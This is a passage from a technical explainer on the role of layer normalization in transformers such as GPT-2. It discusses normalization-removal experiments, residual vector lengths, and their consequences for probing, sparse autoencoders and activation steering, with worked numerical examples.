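An increase of 0.067 in loss means that the model assigns the correct token about 6.5% less probability, as a geometric mean. The increase is a quarter of the difference in loss between GPT-2 Small and Medium. Baroni and colleagues found that further training didn't close the gap, so normalization seems to give a small but lasting benefit.

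*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a third removal, in a GPT-2-scale model whose attention uses sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. Replacing all 25 normalizations raised the loss by only 0.0087 from the model's starting point. But the removal included 5,000 further training steps, which may have hidden part of its effect on the loss.

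### Where the modified models behave differently

Average loss on familiar text didn't reveal a severe failure in Baroni and colleagues' version of GPT-2 XL. On the more varied text of The Pile, its average loss was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, although its median loss was almost normal, at 1.09 instead of 1.01. Three of the 10,000 text samples caused the high average, with losses of up to 5 million on single tokens. The high losses began at a form feed, a tab and a line break, in combinations that didn't occur in the retraining data.

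The final normalization makes a loss of 5 million practically impossible. GPT-2 XL has width 1,600, so its normalized vectors have length 40, and two logits can differ by at most 40 times the distance between their folded unembedding vectors, plus a constant. That distance would have to be about 125,000 to produce such a loss. Dividing by a constant instead removes this limit, so an unusually long residual vector produces correspondingly extreme logits.

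The failure isn't inevitable, however. Kanavalau and colleagues report that GPT-2 XL reaches a loss of 2.65 on The Pile without any normalization and 2.53 with only the final normalization, compared with 2.47 for the control.

The modified models are also too confident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose to 0.034 from what is probably 0.019 (the paper gives 0.0019, but with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020). Baroni and colleagues also replaced the activation of each of the three strongest entropy neurons with its average. This raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without normalization. This is expected because a neuron that acts only through the scale can do nothing once the scale is constant.

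Baroni and colleagues doubt that losing these neurons explains all of the overconfidence. Kanavalau and colleagues' analysis suggests another contributing cause. Without a final normalization, lengthening the final vector reduces the loss if the correct token already has the highest logit. For example, with two tokens and logits of 2 and 0, the loss is 0.127. Doubling the vector changes the logits to 4 and 0 and reduces the loss to 0.018. Training therefore keeps increasing the vector's length, which makes the model more confident. The final normalization prevents this because doubling the vector before it doesn't change the logits.

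Kanavalau and colleagues saw the logits grow rapidly in small models trained from scratch without a final normalization. A penalty that held the scale near a fixed target largely stopped the growth. Baroni and colleagues' penalty pulls the scales toward their own current average, which can drift, so it may not have prevented this growth.

### What removal can and can't establish

Baroni and colleagues first concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In the ICLR 2026 version, which has the narrower title *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they claim only that these models can perform comparably without it.

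Removing normalization and retraining shows that a model of this kind can manage without it, but not whether the original model used it. Retraining changes the weights, so the modified model may reach similar predictions in a different way. For example, GPT-2 Medium used its entropy neurons through the final normalization scale. The modified model couldn't, yet its loss was only 0.025 higher. Determining whether the original model used normalization requires examining its own weights.

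Removing the scale without retraining has the opposite weakness. It damages GPT-2 beyond repair, but this doesn't prove that the scale carries information. The blocks were trained on vectors of length √d. With a constant divisor, some tokens' vectors are several times too long, especially that of the first token in a text, and a block can fail on such inputs even if the scale only served to keep their length fixed.

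It is also uncertain whether the results extend to larger and newer models. GPT-2 XL is the largest model for which these experiments report losses, and it is small and old by current standards. In their conference slides, Baroni and colleagues list whether removal works beyond GPT-2 XL "(and Pythia)" as an open question, but they give no sizes or results for Pythia. Kanavalau and colleagues note that they haven't tested the extreme outliers found in modern models. If outlier coordinates act through the scale, as Qiu and colleagues argue, those outliers are where one would expect problems.

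### A test for a particular behavior

A researcher can test the original model directly by exchanging scales between two inputs and leaving the weights alone. The procedure for one normalization is:

1. Choose two inputs of equal length whose outputs differ in the way that needs explaining, such as a confident and an uncertain prediction. Record the scale for every token in both runs.
2. Run the second input with the scales frozen at the first input's values. If the difference between the outputs shrinks, the second input's own scales helped to produce it.
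3. Run the first input unchanged except for its scales, which now come from the second input. If the output moves toward the second input's, the scales alone can produce at least part of the difference.
4. Repeat this for pairs of inputs that don't differ in the relevant way. If their scales differ just as much, the scale probably isn't tracking the property in question.

Suppose the first input leads to the final vector (3, 3, −3, −3), with a scale of 3. A token with the folded unembedding vector (½, ½, −½, −½) then has a logit of 2. Each of the following second inputs gives the same token a logit of 1.2, for different reasons:

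| Second input's vector | Its scale | Its logit | Its logit with the first input's scale | First input's logit with its scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, −1, 1, −7) | 5 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| (4.2, −0.6, 0.6, −4.2) | 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2 |

The scale accounts for the entire difference in the first row and none of it in the second, where the logit differs because the vector has a smaller component along the token's unembedding direction. You can't distinguish the two cases from the logit alone.

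For the final normalization, the test needs only the recorded vectors. For an earlier one, the model has to run again from that point, and the researcher must choose whether to recompute the later scales or freeze them too. Recomputing them shows the full effect of the exchange, while freezing them isolates the normalization under test. The exchanged scales should stay within the range that the block normally receives, to avoid the problem with sudden removal. Exchanging the scales of several normalizations together is also worthwhile, because a large component in the stream affects all of them and changing only one may have little effect.

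If the scale matters, the researcher can use the variances and covariances of the components' outputs to find which components made the scale differ between the two inputs, and then ablate them. The inputs should include rare tokens and unusual formatting, because three odd samples in 10,000 revealed an effect that was not visible in GPT-2 XL's average loss on ordinary text.

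## Choosing where to probe, decompose and steer

A researcher can record a token's vector directly from the residual stream or after the next normalization. Centering and the gain are the same for every token, so a linear method can usually compensate for them. The division removes the vector's length, which differs between layers, positions and texts. When training a classifier on activations, decomposing them into features, or adding a direction to change the model's behavior, the main choice is therefore whether to keep the length.

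### How long residual vectors are

Residual vectors usually get longer with depth, as Heimersheim and Turner pointed out for GPT-2 models in 2023. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, measured growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers they analyzed. Their per-layer growth factors are 1.11, 1.08 and 1.33. These per-layer factors can't hold at every depth, since growth by 1.33 at each of Qwen3-8B-Base's 36 layers would make the vectors more than 25,000 times longer. Total growth also depends on the layers and tokens included, and it was far larger for Adler and colleagues' token averages in GPT-2.

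Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, explain why addition favors growth. If a block adds u to x, the new squared length is

|x + u|² = |x|² + 2x·u + |u|²

Adding a vector perpendicular to x still increases the length. Starting from a vector of length 2, ten additions of length 2 give a length of 6.6 if each is perpendicular to the sum so far, and 22 if they all point in the same direction as x. To keep the length constant, a block's output has to point partly against the existing vector, which is unlikely to happen repeatedly by chance in a high-dimensional space.

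Residual-stream vectors within one layer can have very similar lengths. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, ran 40 prompts through each of seven models and found that the standard deviation of the length was only 2.3–3.6% of the mean. Guda attributes this partly to normalization at layer boundaries, but in a pre-norm model normalization acts on a copy of the vector and doesn't constrain the stream itself.

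Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, used ten collections of text and found that lengths were fairly concentrated in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but varied much more in Gemma. They suspect that Gemma's additional normalizations cause this variation. Guda's seven models, however, include two Gemma models with spreads of just 3.6% and 2.7%. The prompts may explain the disagreement, because Guda's all came from one set of similar questions. Researchers should therefore measure the spread on the texts they are studying.

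The first token of a text often has a much longer vector than the other tokens. In GPT-2 Medium, its vector reaches a length of about 3,600, nearly ten times that of the others. In the version of the model that Baroni and colleagues retrained without normalization, the length stays between about 300 and 500 in all layers. Their training penalized differences in scale, but they saw the same change without the penalty.

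In the retrained model, the share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%, so most of these heads don't need the extra length of its vector. Even in the original model, no head receives the length directly. It may help indirectly, because a long vector keeps almost the same direction when later blocks add to it.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to find out what information they contain. Let w be the weights of a linear probe after folding in the gain and centering, and let c be its constant. On normalized vectors, the probe answers "yes" if

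w·x / s + c > 0, which is the same as w·x + c·s > 0

A linear probe with weights w and constant c classifies a raw vector x as positive if w·x + c > 0. If x is first divided by its scale s, the condition becomes w·x + cs > 0. The two probes agree if c is zero. Otherwise, the normalized probe's threshold on w·x varies with the token's scale, which no fixed weights on the raw vector can reproduce. If all tokens have the same scale, the raw probe can match the normalized one by using a different constant.

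Take w = (½, −½, 0, 0) and three residual vectors:

| Residual vector | Scale | w·x | w·x / s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (10, −10, 10, −10) | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| (3, −3, 9, −9) | 6.71 | 3 | 0.45 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the normalized probe groups the first two and excludes the third. No threshold on the raw scores can do this, because 3 lies between 1 and 10. But a raw probe with other weights can, such as (1, 0, −½, 0), which gives scores of 0.5, 5 and −1.5. A wide model has many more directions available for a probe, so the division may rarely limit it.

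A comparison on syntax supports this. *Representation of syntax in LLMs* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) used structural probes, which try to recover a sentence's grammatical tree from distances between word vectors. Each probe is a matrix that maps the vectors to 64 dimensions, trained so that the squared distance between two words approximates the number of links between them in the tree. The score is the share of links that the reconstructed tree gets right. Distances should be especially sensitive to vector length. For instance, (1, −1, 1, −1) and (10, −10, 10, −10) are 18 apart in the residual stream but identical after normalization.

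Vigneaux and colleagues compared probes on raw and normalized vectors in the 12-layer version of GPT-2. The best probe on raw vectors recovered 77.55% of the links in the development set, and the best on normalized vectors recovered 77.41%, a difference of about 47 links out of 33,686. Averaged over all depths, normalized vectors scored half a percentage point lower. The gap exceeded 1.5 points only at the deepest positions, where the raw vectors grow sharply. The comparison covers one model and one task, so it doesn't rule out larger differences elsewhere. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) cites earlier work in which normalized activations improved the accuracy of several kinds of classifier.

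Aparin and Gaintseva tested directly whether the length carries the information. In seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, they trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on raw vectors, on vectors scaled to length 1, and on the length alone. The probes on raw and scaled vectors had nearly the same accuracy, and the probes on length alone were close to chance. This is good evidence that the length carries little information about these three concepts, but a linear probe on a single number can only set one threshold, so it would miss, for example, a concept that goes with medium lengths. The result is also weak evidence about properties that one might expect to find in the length, such as a token's position.

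In one experiment, Guda instead intervened on ten models at an early layer, changing the part of the residual vector that lies outside the directions most closely tied to the prediction. This part covers more than 99% of the dimensions. Halving it changed the predicted probabilities by 0.047 nats, a unit of divergence between distributions. Randomly shuffling its coordinates and flipping their signs, which preserves its length, changed them by 2.85 nats. Guda concludes that direction matters far more than magnitude. But if this part makes up most of the vector's length, halving it nearly halves the whole vector. The next normalization would cancel that, so part of the result would follow from the architecture.

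The residual vector's length can still affect later computation, because the same addition turns a long vector less than a short one. A block can't correct for this, since its input doesn't include the length. Figliolia and Millidge point out that a block can only match the size of its output to the average token, so its effect is too weak on some tokens and too strong on others.

One architecture stores direction and length separately and makes each block's effect on the direction independent of the length. It outperformed ordinary transformers, with larger gains in deeper models. But it also makes other changes, such as removing the part of each block's output that is parallel to the residual stream, so we can't tell from the gains how much the dependence on length alone hurts performance.

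Whether to probe the raw or the normalized vector depends on the question. The normalized vector is the one to use for finding out what the next component can read, because a probe on the raw vector may succeed by using the length, which the next component doesn't receive. The raw vector is better for finding out what the stream contains for any later use. Training a probe on each, and a third on the length alone, shows whether the distinction matters for the property in question.

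### Sparse autoencoders

For a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a learned dictionary, Dhor and Chen write the usual training loss as the average over tokens of

|x − x′|² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

where x′ is the reconstruction, zⱼ is the coefficient of direction j, and λ sets how strongly training favors few and small coefficients.

Because the error is squared, long vectors contribute much more to the total than short ones. Suppose the first token's vector has length 3,600, the others have length 400, and the autoencoder makes a 10% relative error on each. The squared errors are 360² = 129,600 and 40² = 1,600, so the first token counts 81 times as much as any other. In a text of 512 tokens, it would account for 14% of the total error. Training would then use part of the dictionary for a single position that carries little information about the text. Leaving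 out first tokens avoids this particular problem.

Dividing each layer's activations by a constant, chosen so that their average length is the same at every layer, makes the sparsity penalty comparable across layers and doesn't change these proportions. Without this scaling, if activations are 4.3 times longer at a later layer, the squared error grows by a factor of 18.5 and the penalty by only 4.3. The same λ is then 4.3 times weaker relative to the error, so the autoencoder will tend to use more directions.

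Dividing each activation by its own scale s gives every token the same weight in the loss. It also measures errors as later components receive them, since normalization turns a small error e in the residual stream into an error of about e/s. An error of length 40 affects those components far more in a vector of length 400 than in one of length 3,600, but a loss on raw vectors penalizes both equally.

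An autoencoder's squared-error loss treats errors in all directions alike. A reconstruction of 0.9x has the same squared error as x plus a perpendicular error a tenth as long as x. After layer normalization, the next component receives the same input from 0.9x as from x, while the perpendicular error turns its input by 5.7 degrees. Training on normalized vectors doesn't remove this mismatch, but researchers can avoid it during evaluation by normalizing the reconstruction before comparing it with the original.

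If each token's activation is divided by its scale, the dictionary no longer describes the length. To put a reconstruction back into the stream, a researcher has to multiply it by the original scale. Otherwise its length would be wrong, and the outputs of later blocks would change its direction too much or too little. Dhor and Chen note a more general limit of both forms, which is that the loss covers only one layer's activations and doesn't account for how later layers will use them.

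### Adding a steering vector

Steering changes a model's behavior by altering its activations while it runs. In the simplest method, a researcher computes the difference between the average activations for two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and adds a multiple of this difference to the residual stream.

Let x be the centered residual vector and v a centered steering vector perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras, their sum has length √(|x|² + |v|²). Normalization restores the length to √d, so the steering turns the normalized vector by an angle θ, where

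tan θ = |v| / |x|

Everything that was in the normalized vector before shrinks by the factor cos θ, and the steered direction receives a share of sin θ.

For example, suppose x is (2, 2, −2, −2), which normalizes to (1, 1, −1, −1). Adding v = (2, −2, 2, −2), which has the same norm as x, gives (4, 0, 0, −4), which normalizes to (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41). This normalized vector is 45 degrees from the original, and its component in the original direction is 1.41 instead of 2. Adding 3v to x instead gives (8, −4, 4, −8), which normalizes to (1.26, −0.63, 0.63, −1.26) and reduces that component to 0.63.

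| Length of v relative to x | Angle | Share of the steered direction | What remains of other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 26.6° | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 71.6° | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 84.3° | 0.995 | 0.10 |

The effect on the steered direction saturates. Raising the steering vector's ratio from 1 to 3 increases its share by only a third, but cuts everything else the next component receives by more than half. This may be one reason strong steering often makes text incoherent.

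If v isn't perpendicular to x, the rotation θ also depends on the angle φ between them. If k is the length of v divided by the length of x, then tan θ = k sin φ / (1 + k cos φ). When the two lengths are equal, θ is half of φ, so the same vector turns a token by 30 degrees if they start 60 degrees apart and by 60 degrees if they start 120 degrees apart. The sum can't turn past the direction of v, however long v is. Vu and Nguyen note that addition can therefore only produce rotations of less than 180 degrees.

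Adding a steering vector v of fixed length turns x less at later layers, where x is longer. Suppose v is as long as x at an early layer and turns it by 45 degrees. If x is 4.3 times longer at a later layer, as in GPT-2 Small, adding the same v there turns it by only 13 degrees. If x is 1.5 times longer, as in Gemma-2-2B, the angle is 34 degrees. Comparing layers at one fixed steering strength therefore mixes differences in the model's sensitivity with differences in how far x turns.

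The strength of steering also differs between tokens at the same layer. A steering vector of length 400 turns a vector of the same length by 45 degrees, but turns a first-token vector of length 3,600 by only 6 degrees. The ratio |v|/|x| or the angle is therefore more informative than the multiplier alone. For a LayerNorm model, one should center both vectors before computing either measure.

### Rotating instead of adding

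Several methods from 2025 and 2026 set an activation's angle directly and keep its length constant. Vu and Nguyen choose a fixed plane that contains the steering direction and rotate each activation's component in that plane to a chosen angle. The angle can be anywhere in the full circle, and the component perpendicular to the plane doesn't change. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and report that rotation largely preserved general language performance.

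The method acts after each normalization, so it changes the components' inputs but not the residual stream itself. If the gains are unequal, the vectors it acts on lie on an ellipsoid. A rotation preserves a vector's length but can move it off the ellipsoid, to a point that normalization would never produce.

Other methods rotate the residual vector itself. *Spherical Steering* (You et al., 2026) compares an activation's similarity to the target direction and to its opposite. As *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes it, the method rotates the activation toward the target only if the activation is sufficiently more similar to the opposite. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) scales an activation to length 1, rotates it and then restores its length. It sets each token's target alignment in proportion to its current alignment, because bringing an unrelated token to the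 same target alignment would require a large rotation. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) also moves activations along a sphere and restores their length, on the grounds that activations within a layer have similar lengths.

Aparin and Gaintseva compared six ways of steering with the same direction. The methods differ in whether they preserve the length and whether they give every token the same final cosine with the steering direction:

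| Method | Preserves length | Same cosine for every token |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector | no | no |
| Add a fixed vector, then restore the length | yes | no |
| Rotate by a fixed angle | yes | no |
| Add a different amount for each token | no | yes |
| Rotate to a target cosine | yes | yes |
| Rotate to a target cosine, then rescale | no | yes |

The experiments steered every token at three quarters of each model's depth and measured damage by perplexity (the exponential of the average prediction loss) on ordinary text. At a target cosine of 0.7, rotating at constant length raised perplexity much more than adding a different amount of the steering vector for each token, although both methods produce exactly the same direction. Making the rotated vector 1.2 times as long reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the effect on the target behavior by no more than about 2.5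 percentage points.

In a pre-norm model, the next block receives the same input whatever the steered vector's length, apart from the effect of ε, so it produces the same output. It therefore can't benefit from the extra capacity for other information that Aparin and Gaintseva suggest a longer vector has. Length matters only because this output, and those of later blocks, change the direction of a longer vector less. The benefit of a longer vector must therefore come from changing the balance between the steered vector and what later blocks add to it. Later blocks may produce poor outputs from a strongly steered input, and a longer vector may limit the damage.

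When the researchers added the same vector to all tokens, restoring the residual vectors' original lengths afterward hardly changed the results. At large strengths, rotating all tokens by a fixed angle led to much higher perplexity than adding a fixed vector and restoring the length, although both methods preserve length. So how the rotation is distributed over tokens also matters. Adding a fixed vector hardly turns very long residual vectors, such as the first token's, while rotating by a fixed angle turns them as much as the rest. This could explain part of the difference in perplexity, but the experiments don't isolate this effect.

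A direction that works well for probing may not be the best one for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested a series of directions on both tasks and found that different parts of the series did best on each. The same held when the researchers rotated activations instead of adding to them. With rotation, an intermediate direction for truthfulness in a Llama model had 1.73 times the steering effect of the difference between averages, but the comparison isn't fair because the researchers matched strengths on neutral text, which allowed a larger intervention for the intermediate directions on the task itself.

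### Features that share one scale

Steering reduces every other feature because all features share one scale, and the same happens without any intervention. Menary and colleagues argued in 2024, according to Guda, that parts of the residual stream in a pre-norm model can work independently only if they lie in approximately orthogonal subspaces and each keeps a constant length.

Suppose one subspace contains a = (3, 3, −3, −3) and another contains b. A component that reads only the first subspace receives a divided by the scale of a + b:

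| b | Length of b | Scale | What the component receives of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 3 | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (4, −4, 4, −4) | 8 | 5 | (0.6, 0.6, −0.6, −0.6) |
| (4, −4, −4, 4) | 8 | 5 | (0.6, 0.6, −0.6, −0.6) |
| (5.66, 0, 0, −5.66) | 8 | 6.48 | (0.46, 0.46, −0.46, −0.46) |
| (−5.66, 0, 0, 5.66) | 8 | 2.83 | (1.06, 1.06, −1.06, −1.06) |

The first row shows the effect of changing b's length. In the second and third rows, b changes direction but keeps its length and stays perpendicular to a, so the component's input doesn't change. In the last two rows, b keeps its length but isn't perpendicular to a, and the scale depends on whether a and b reinforce or oppose each other.

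This interference can change which token an attention head attends to most. Suppose a head's query has a dot product of 6 with one token's centered vector and 5 with another's. If layer normalization divides those vectors by scales of 3 and 2, the scores become 2 and 2.5, and the head attends more to the second token. The first token scores lower because components unrelated to the query made its vector longer.

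The requirement is strict only for large components. If a vector consists of 100 perpendicular features of length 1 and one of them doubles in length, the squared length rises from 100 to 103, and normalization shrinks the other features by 1.5%. Many small fluctuations also tend to cancel out. But if one feature accounts for half of the squared length, doubling it shrinks the others by 37%.

The small spread of lengths that Guda measured is only weak evidence for the argument, because the total length can stay constant while the component in one subspace grows and the component in another shrinks. Testing the claim requires measuring the length within each subspace. The spread in Gemma also suggests that the total length isn't constant in every model.

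The evidence that interference occurs is stronger. In Adler and colleagues' predictions, errors in a few dominant coordinates spread to all the others through the scale. Entropy neurons and the outlier coordinates that Qiu and colleagues studied appear to adjust the rest of the vector through the same effect, so interference isn't always a defect.

Steering vectors applied together interfere with each other, so their effects don't simply add. Suppose two steering vectors are each as long as the residual vector, and perpendicular to it and to each other. After normalization scales the sum to unit length, each steering vector contributes a component of length 0.58, instead of the 0.71 it would contribute alone. The original content also falls to 0.58. A researcher who tunes each vector's strength separately will therefore find both effects weaker in combination, even if no later component responds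 to the two together.
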